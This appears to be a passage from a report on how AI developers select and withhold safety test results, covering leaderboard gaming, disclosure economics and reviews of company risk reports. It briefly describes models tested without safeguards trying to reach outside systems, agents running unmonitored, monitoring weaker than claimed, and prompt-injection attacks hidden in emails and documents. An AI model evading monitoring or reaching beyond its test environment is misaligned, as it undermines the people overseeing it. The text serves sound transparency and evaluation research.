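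The sponsors' option probably makes the table look slightly better than the market, because a sponsor that expected a bad grade could choose not to use the option. The results page does not mark which systems, if any, entered this way. Labeling them would let readers account for this.

Developers can also practise before an official test. They can run an offline version as often as they like. An online version uses MLCommons' private grader and about half of the prompts, and MLCommons describes it as a very close approximation to the official test. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid developers to publish practice results. This rule prevents a company from advertising a practice score as an official grade, but it also lets a developer do badly in practice and never request an official test, with no public record of either.

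### Developers that opted out

MLCommons released a French version of its AILuminate benchmark in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The French version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for only three systems. Mistral Large with output moderation is rated Very Good, and Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini are rated Good. It also lists three systems that met the requirements for inclusion but whose providers opted out: xAI's Grok-3-Preview-02-24, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS-20250226 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 49b Nemotron Super. MLCommons says these providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted.

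With an opt-out list, readers can see how many systems are missing, and that they are missing because their providers declined, not because of a failed run or a lack of interest. All three graded systems are Good or better, but the other three eligible systems have no grade, so the share of eligible systems that deserve at least a Good could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The English page has no opt-out list, so readers cannot tell whether anyone declined.

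MLCommons does not say which of the two reasons applies to each of the three systems. If a provider prohibited benchmarking, there is probably no result. If it asked for results to be omitted, it may have done so after seeing a bad grade or before any test took place. The list is undated, but the date in the name of Tencent's model shows that it is from 26 February 2025 or later.

The more strongly bad results lead developers to opt out, the more suspicion an opt-out deserves. Suppose one in five eligible systems would be graded Fair or Poor. If the developers of those systems opt out half the time, and other developers a tenth of the time, 56% of the systems on the opt-out list would have been graded Fair or Poor. If all developers opt out equally often, the figure is 20%, the same as among all eligible systems. Readers cannot tell from the list alone which case is closer to the truth.

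Developers can have ordinary reasons to opt out. xAI's entry was a preview, and a company might not want a lasting grade for a model it is about to change. NVIDIA's absence is more surprising because the AILuminate paper's first author works there. A company can evidently opt out even when some of its employees support the test. NVIDIA's model had 49 billion parameters, too many to serve as a reference, so leaving it out did not change any other model's grade.

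MLCommons has since announced a policy on which systems AILuminate will include. The aim is to cover as many systems on the market as possible and keep the results up to date, while giving developers a practice test and advance notice. This is better than relying on volunteers, because MLCommons can now consider a system without its developer coming forward. But the French page refers to "inclusion requirements", which suggests that the page already follows this policy and that developers can still opt out after receiving notice. For a draft benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), MLCommons tested open-weight models and removed their names from the report. Developers have no need to opt out when results are anonymous, but such results, like the UK institute's, do not help buyers.

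### The luckiest of ten versions

A developer that tests many versions and publishes the best score will usually report too low a violation rate, even if all the versions are equally safe. Suppose that ten versions each have a true violation rate of 5%, and that the developer tests each one on 100 separate prompts. The chance that one version has at least k violations is P(X ≥ k), where X is its number of violations. The lowest of the ten counts is at least k only if all ten are, which has a probability of P(X ≥ k)¹⁰. Adding up these probabilities for every k from 1 upwards gives the average lowest count:

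average lowest count = P(X ≥ 1)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 2)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 3)¹⁰ + …

For example, a single version has at least three violations 88% of the time, but all ten do so only 28% of the time. The sum is about 1.97 violations, so the best version appears to have a rate of about 2.0%. The next table gives the average lowest rate for other numbers of versions and prompts, with a true rate of 5% throughout.

| Versions tested | 100 prompts each | 600 prompts each | 12,000 prompts each |
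|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 4.6% |

When a developer publishes the lowest rate from ten versions, selection lowers the published rate by 3 percentage points on 100 prompts but only 1.3 points on 600, because scores vary more by chance on small tests. The effect is smaller if all ten versions answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, because their scores then rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the lowest rate on 600 prompts would average about 4.1%.

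A confidence interval does not reveal the problem, because the usual formula assumes the developer ran only one test. If a version with a true rate of 5% is tested on 600 prompts, its 95% Wilson interval lies entirely below 5% about 2% of the time. If the developer tests ten such versions and picks the one with the best result, this happens about 18% of the time.

Even a large test can give the wrong grade when a system's true violation rate is close to a threshold. A system with a true rate of 0.15% would have 18 violations on average in AILuminate's 12,000 prompts. It needs 12 or fewer for an overall grade of Excellent, which it would get in about 9% of tests. If its developer could submit ten versions with that same rate and keep the best result, the chance of getting an Excellent would be about 62%. MLCommons guards against this by not allowing official tests on demand.

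In practice, versions differ, and the one with the best score is often safer than average. Suppose the ten versions' true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On 600 prompts, the version with the lowest score would on average have an observed rate of about 3.0% and a true rate of about 3.8%. On 100 prompts, the figures would be about 1.7% and 4.4%. So more than half of the apparent improvement is real on the larger test, but only about a fifth on the smaller one. In both cases the developer is right to choose that version, but should test it again on new prompts before publishing a rate.

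### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing involves a general preference leaderboard, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which assumes that an AI model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time.

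In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million contests between models on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests themselves in early 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of these versions.

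They then simulated a developer whose versions averaged 1200 points, and the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above that. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a larger gain, about 100 points, from only ten versions.

They also entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Judging by the published intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in quality.

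Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from noise.

Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The gain in the paper's simulation depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, and Arena objected that the simulation originally used an arbitrary figure for this. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by Arena's operators, distinguishes choosing a better model, which they consider part of a benchmark's purpose, from choosing a lucky score. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6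 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Most of the 50-point gain in the paper's simulation therefore presumably comes from real differences between versions.

Those differences may not make a model better outside Arena. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI grader, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. Even so, a developer that picks the best of 27 versions by Arena score is selecting for whatever Arena's users like, which may include things that have little to do with quality.

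The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret and unfair. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. The old *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models, but Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the policy had not made this clear. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as disclosed in the paper. Arena has since become a large business. In *Closing Keynote*, Chiang (2026), one of its founders, put its annualised revenue at $100 million eight months after it released its evaluation product.

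Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations. By September 2025, the company, then called LMArena, stated in its policy that all providers could test several versions (LMArena, 2025). If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had effectively removed 205 models but officially listed only 47. Under Arena's later policy (Arena, 2026), nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score.

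Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still shares that model's results only with them. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score but may not remove it. If a model's score from 3,000 old votes is 11 points too high and Arena combines those votes with 2,000 new ones, the score will still be about 7 points too high.

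No one seems to have done a comparable audit of a safety leaderboard, so the size of the effect there is unknown. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that compares 27 models on 90,000 real agent sessions and covers failures such as deleting files without permission. If private testing affects which model versions enter that index, the paper's criticisms will also apply to it.

### When the tested version is not the released one

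AILuminate's English results show that a model's safety grade can depend on which version is tested. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were both graded Fair when MLCommons tested them through Mistral's ordinary developer interface, and Good when output moderation filtered their responses. MLCommons lists all four results, so a company that uses the models without the filter can see that the lower grade applies.

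The grades do not show how much the filter helped. A system can move from Fair to Good if its violation rate falls from just over to just under 1.5 times the reference rate, or from almost 3 times to just over half of it. So the filter could have removed almost none of the violations or about five-sixths of them.

MLCommons treats a system as a different one after any change that affects its answers, including a change to its standing instructions. Ghosh and colleagues let developers advertise a grade only for a system with the same instructions, weights and safety features as the tested one. Anyone who breaks the rules may face a public correction or a permanent ban. MLCommons also promised to retest systems periodically, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. It checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations, so a small unannounced change could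 go unnoticed for some time.

Arena had a prominent case in April 2025. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the publicly released version and promised to update their policies. Arena now lets developers show a model on its site up to two weeks before general release, but they must confirm in writing that it is identical to the release version. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

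Later changes can be just as hard to follow. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change but gives no reason. Arena may have discarded the older votes because the model had been updated, but readers cannot tell.

A mismatch between the tested and released versions can also make the released model look worse than it is. If a tester finds a fault and the developer fixes it before release, the published score reflects a fault that the released model doesn't have. The developer should then publish the results from before and after the fix and explain what it changed.

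### Reasons to test in private

The best reason for private testing is that it lets developers find and fix faults. OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on tests of a model the public had never used. If developers had to publish every test of every version immediately, they would have a reason to run fewer tests and to avoid those most likely to reveal serious problems.

Developers also need to choose between versions. Singh and colleagues note that a company typically finishes development with several candidates, each better at different tasks. A safety test can help the company choose, but it is hard to test publicly without revealing an unreleased product. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, including keeping a model anonymous before its release. Arena adds that its tests give the public a say in which versions developers release, which companies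 would otherwise decide privately.

These are reasons to keep early results private for a while, but not to publish the best of them as the model's score. A developer could instead compare ten versions on AILuminate's public practice prompts, submit one for the official test and accept whatever grade it gets. Luck with the practice prompts would not carry over, because the official prompts are different. But if the developer had used the same grader in practice, the grader's consistent mistakes would affect both results. A version that phrases harmful answers in a way the grader tends to miss would do well both times, and probably only people reading its responses would notice.

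## Which results developers choose to publish

After testing the version it plans to release, a developer still has to decide whether to publish the result. Economists have studied similar decisions by sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if good sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers will assume that sellers who offer no proof have something to hide.

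### Why silence should reveal bad news

Suppose that developers' violation rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and that every developer has an accurate test result. If nobody publishes, readers will assume that each developer has the average rate, 5%. Every developer with a lower rate then gains by publishing. Once they publish, the silent developers are those between 5% and 10%, so readers assume 7.5% for them. Developers between 5% and 7.5% now have a reason to publish, and when they do, the assumed rate for the rest rises to 8.75%. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with rates very close to 10% are silent.

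If developers and readers behaved like this, selective disclosure would do little harm, because readers would learn as much from a missing result as from a bad one. But the argument assumes that publishing is free and that readers know a result exists, notice when it is missing, and can trust what developers publish. These assumptions often fail in AI safety testing.

Even a small burden from publishing is enough to keep the worst results unpublished. Suppose a developer dislikes that burden as much as having readers think its violation rate is one percentage point higher. Developers with rates below 8% still publish. Readers assume the silent ones have a rate of 9%, the average of rates between 8% and 10%. Publishing would therefore lower readers' estimate for a developer at 8.5% by only half a point, which is less than the one-point burden. If the burden were equivalent to five points,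 no developer would publish.

A safe developer also has less reason to publish a score if readers will only half believe it. The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), but it has to assume that official company reports are truthful because it cannot verify them.

There is also little sign that users avoid models with poor safety documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model's documentation contained. Counting terms is a crude way to measure documentation, and people choose models for many reasons. Still, if poor documentation put many users off, the more popular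 models should have been better documented.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing which results are bad. A lower violation rate is clearly better, but a high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator and attract a customer that wants to find flaws in its own software. A developer could withhold such a score because it was alarmingly high or disappointingly low.

### When readers do not know whether a test exists

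In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Some companies are silent because they have no information, so those with bad news can stay silent without outsiders knowing the reason.

In the example above, suppose that a share q of developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. The untested developers have an average rate of 5%. Tested developers publish if their rate is below some cutoff t, in percent, and otherwise stay silent. Those who hide a result make up (1 − q)(10 − t)/10 of all developers and have an average rate of (10 + t)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average rate of all silent developers:

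t = [ 5q + (1 − q) × (10 − t)/10 × (10 + t)/2 ] / [ q + (1 − q) × (10 − t)/10 ]

This simplifies to a quadratic equation with the solution t = 10/(1 + √q). The next table shows what it implies.

| Developers with no test | Highest rate that a developer publishes | Tested developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 24% | 68% |
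| 25% | 6.7% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 49% | 5% |

Even if only one developer in 100 skips the test, about one in 11 of the others can benefit from hiding its result. Hiding a bad result works better when more developers skip testing. When half of developers have no test result, one with a violation rate of 9% can stay silent and readers will assume 5.9%. Readers also assume 5.9% instead of 5% for the developers that really have no result, which makes those developers look worse.

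Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the model's safety. According to the article, V3.2 is probably too weak to be dangerous. But DeepSeek released the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and a developer cannot take those back if someone later finds a dangerous capability.

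A developer that has not run a test could say so. Readers could not verify this, but a developer with a bad result would have to lie to say the same, which is riskier than saying nothing. If most developers that had not run the test said so, silence would again be a sign of a bad result.

### Published results for Chinese models

The largest count of published safety results so far covers Chinese developers. In October 2026 the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of these releases (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model. Only nine (1.1%) had one by launch, so the first users of the other 22 had to decide whether to rely on the model without it. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all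 for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too general to count.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news article, explains that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests, but the statement gives no result for any particular model.

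SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship model's result for other sizes of the same model. Under this rule, a company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest has a disclosure rate of 12.5%, while a company that releases one model and publishes its results has a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using these rates to rank companies on safety. The rule is still reasonable, because a smaller version may have weaker safeguards than the flagship, and its users have no published result for it.

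Including research models matters much less. The 857 releases consist of 741 product models and 116 research models. Even if all 31 published results were for product models, the rate among those would be only 4.2%. A breakdown by year might matter more, since the total combines recent releases with some from before chatbots were widely used.

*Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a Reuters report in French by Baptista, notes that the count covers only published results and doesn't show whether the companies tested their models internally. Dye's argument gives a rough idea of how much of the silence could come from companies hiding bad results. In the example above, the share of developers that stay silent is √q, where q is the share with no test result. If half of the 857 releases had a result, about 71% would be silent, far below the actual 96.4%.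 To reach 96.4% in this simple model, about 93% of releases would need to have no result. So either the companies rarely tested these versions, or they withheld results for reasons other than bad scores, perhaps because few customers asked.

CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, tests the safety of models from Chinese companies. Its tests have found high risks, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Readers therefore cannot find out which models did badly. CAICT can also be selective about the topics it reports. Its benchmark has covered power-seeking, for example, but its May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up (ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*).

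Outsiders with access to a model can fill some of the gaps in what its developer publishes. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, published no results on whether attackers can hijack the model when it works as an agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore ran its own tests with 31 public attacks, which hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, CAISI chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. Using separate scenarios avoids overstating the success rate of an attack that was chosen partly by luck.

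SemiAnalysis published no comparable figure for US developers, so the 3.6% figure for Chinese companies doesn't by itself show that they publish a smaller share of results than US companies do. Leading US companies have published safety reports for some major launches, but a fair comparison would also have to count their smaller models, older versions and research releases.

### How the leading companies compare

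The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison between countries, although it grades companies instead of counting results. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade it on six subjects. Two of these bear on disclosure:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
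| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

The three Chinese companies do much worse on disclosure than the three leaders, but so do xAI in the US and Mistral in France.

The "information sharing" grade covers ten matters, including whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, reports serious incidents, supports AI safety laws, and has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. None of the ten is the share of its safety results that a company publishes. The risk assessment grade has more to do with test results, as it covers tests of dangerous capabilities, disclosure of how the company ran them, and outside review.

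Both grades rely mostly on what companies choose to reveal, so an F for risk assessment may mean that a company ran few tests or that it published few. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which. A survey let companies provide missing information, but only five of the nine answered, and it was the first time since the index began that xAI did not respond.

The index's reviewers found three omissions at nearly every company. No company had run a trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic's November 2026 system card has since reported two exercises with experts. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies also said little about risks from models that their own staff were already using. Only OpenAI explained how the timing of outside testing related to internal use, and it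 said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A reader could easily miss these omissions, because a report of good results doesn't list the tests that nobody planned.

A looser definition of disclosure gives much higher figures. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. But many of these fields contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no information about how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. SemiAnalysis would not have counted such warnings. The two studies cover different models, but most of the gap between 75.2% and 3.6% probably comes from what they accepted as disclosure.

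### What detailed reports leave out

Companies that publish long reports also choose what goes into them. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

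Of the 23 criteria assessed, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual tests did worse. The best test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met only 8 of 22. The best result was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. For example, on a virology test that all three used, Google gave confidence intervals but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not confidence intervals.

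Google's report left out human experts' scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its ability was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who knew that Gemini performed about as well as experts could judge the risk very differently from readers who knew only that it had improved on earlier models.

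The format of a test can also hide a change. For example, o3 tied with its predecessor o1 on the easier version of the virology test but beat it on the harder one. OpenAI stated which format it had used but did not warn that the easier one might no longer separate strong models, so readers had no way to know that the tie might be misleading. OpenAI may not have meant to hide the gain, since the test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a format change it had made to a different laboratory test.

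None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. One of these criteria is including an example question. The Opus 4 report mentions a private test with 33 questions on bioweapons, but readers cannot tell whether the questions require simple facts or detailed planning. Another is fully describing how testers tried to bring out the model's best performance, since their methods can have a large effect on the score.

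A third question is what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how several results together would raise its estimate of the risk. Without such a rule, a developer whose model crosses one threshold can argue that the other tests outweigh that result. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may need to use judgment, and suggest that they publish an indicative set of worrying results without promising to follow it mechanically.

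The study covers only three reports, all from companies with better-than-average disclosure, so its figures do not describe the whole industry. The figures are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### Results before and after safeguards

A test can measure what a model can do, or what it will do for a user after the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish both results. Either result alone can make very different models look the same.

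Suppose two models, with their safeguards on, each give useful help with 2% of a set of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, model A would help with 4% and model B with 80%. If a table gives only the results with safeguards, the models look equally safe. But if someone finds a trick that defeats the safeguards on half of the requests, A's rate rises to 3% and B's to 41%. A buyer who relies on B therefore needs to know how well its safeguards resist attack. Publishing only the 80% is just as misleading, because readers can't tell whether the safeguards bring the rate down to 2% or to 60%.

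The result without safeguards matters even more for models whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can try to train the refusals away. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals its weights.

Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 to show how the two results combine. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

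| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. The last three models looked similar on compliance, although o1 would have been more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues set arbitrary limits of 60% for ability and 20% for compliance, so the study illustrates the method and is not a formal judgment on these models.

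They also found that developers reported these two results inconsistently. OpenAI gave both for o1. Anthropic gave results for a version of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused, without defining what that meant, and none with full safeguards. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with full safeguards. Meta wrote only that it had found no meaningful increase in what malicious users of Llama 3.1 could do. These reports describe old models. Anthropic's more recent results with and without standing instructions show how informative a pair of figures can be, although they measure only one layer of protection.

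DeepSeek has published an unfavourable jailbreak result for its own model. According to linguasinica, in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a figure in the company's technical papers shows that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system solved the problem. The China Media Project, a research group, then tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where this system was presumably running, and easily obtained dangerous instructions. This informal trial cannot show how often jailbreaks succeed when all safeguards are in place. To support its claim, DeepSeek would have needed to publish a test of the full system.

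A model can also have a low compliance rate because it refuses too much. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended that developers measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals while failing people in a crisis. Anthropic also warned that a model tested without the usual safeguards may try to reach systems outside the test. That risk is a reason to isolate such tests carefully and perhaps to run fewer of them, but it does not apply to publishing results that already exist.

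### What reviewers saw in Anthropic's internal reports

Readers can rarely compare a public safety report with what the developer left out of it. In 2026, several reviews by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models for developers, came close to making that comparison.

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards.

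The omission changed the reasons for believing the conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. Someone who trusted it because of the monitoring would have expected it to stay true as models improved, while someone who trusted it because of limited capability would expect it to stop being true.

Even the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had put in its internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. If a company does use a veto, the public may never learn that a review took place, which is Dye's problem again. Published reviews could then be more favourable on average than all the reviews written. METR's record suggests that Anthropic has not used its power in this way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, used non-public evidence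 about an earlier report from February 2026 and found that the earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic has also disclosed its own lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses several from the August report, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Such admissions make a report more believable, but readers still cannot use them to estimate how serious the missing examples are.

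METR's later agreement with Anthropic gave readers more information about what was missing. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

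A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. In contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report noted.

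Readers can use these statements to judge how far they can check a conclusion for themselves. They could mostly follow METR's reasoning from the published evidence for the spring report, but had to rely more on METR's judgment for the November report. METR accepts no payment from the companies for its work, but it needs their permission to see internal data, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

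### Reasons for withholding results

Developers give several legitimate reasons for leaving things out. Each one covers certain details, and usually leaves a good deal that the developer could still publish:

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | Dangerous answers, working attacks, names of pathogens | The score, the number of items and an edited example |
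| Test leakage | Nearly all questions and answers | The score, the topics and one or two examples |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and plans for unreleased models | Safety results for released models |
| Cost | Nothing that the developer has already measured | A list of the tests that it did not run |

The strongest reason to withhold the content of a test is that publishing it could be dangerous. A transcript of a model solving a weapons-production problem could help someone repeat the work, but a score of 17 out of 33 could not. Attackers might, however, use a very high score to choose which model to try. In that case the developer could report only whether the model passed a threshold set in advance, which is the minimum Bowen and colleagues recommend. Some dangers are temporary. Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak, for example, it has less reason to keep the details secret.

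If test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores too high. This risk justifies hiding most of a test. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example is much less risky than publishing the full set, and that developers can black out the example's most sensitive parts, as OpenAI has done. MLCommons goes further by publishing practice prompts for AILuminate. The risk of leakage cannot justify hiding a score, the number of questions or a confidence interval, because nobody can train a model on those.

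Redactions made to protect trade secrets are harder for outsiders to judge. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company had redacted much of METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The argument is plausible, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risks that worried METR. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot weigh these two considerations without seeing the redacted material. As with hazardous details, Reed and colleagues suggest a public statement from an independent organisation that has seen the full material.

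The risk of copying by competitors is a much stronger reason for a company to withhold how it builds its models than how often they fail. A competitor can copy little from a 5% violation rate. Publishing the rate may lose the developer some customers, but they would leave because they had learned something they wanted to know.

Cost can explain why a developer did not test every version, since running a full set of dangerous-capability tests on each small variant among hundreds of releases would be expensive. If a smaller version is weaker than the flagship at every relevant task, the flagship's score may be a reasonable upper estimate of what the smaller version can do. The smaller version's refusals need a separate test, because a weaker model does not necessarily refuse harmful requests more reliably. Cost is unlikely to explain why a developer left out a result it already had, since adding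 it to a table takes little work.

Developers may also fear that readers will misunderstand a result, for example by treating a score measured without safeguards as the danger from the finished product. Labeling that score and publishing the corresponding score with safeguards would prevent most such misunderstandings. A developer with a good reason to withhold a result can still name the test and give the reason, as health agencies do when they footnote a hidden percentage. If that became normal, readers would have better grounds to be suspicious of an unexplained gap.

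## Proposed standards for reporting a score

Since 2025, researchers, governments and one leading developer have published voluntary advice on what should accompany a score. Most of it deals better with random error than with selective disclosure, because it covers how to describe the results in a report but rarely covers listing the results left out.

### Where the proposals come from

The most detailed proposal is STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist that one of them had written earlier. Three of them extended it separately and merged their drafts, and 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society commented on the result. Five people used a near-final version to score two real model reports so the group could find and fix unclear wording.

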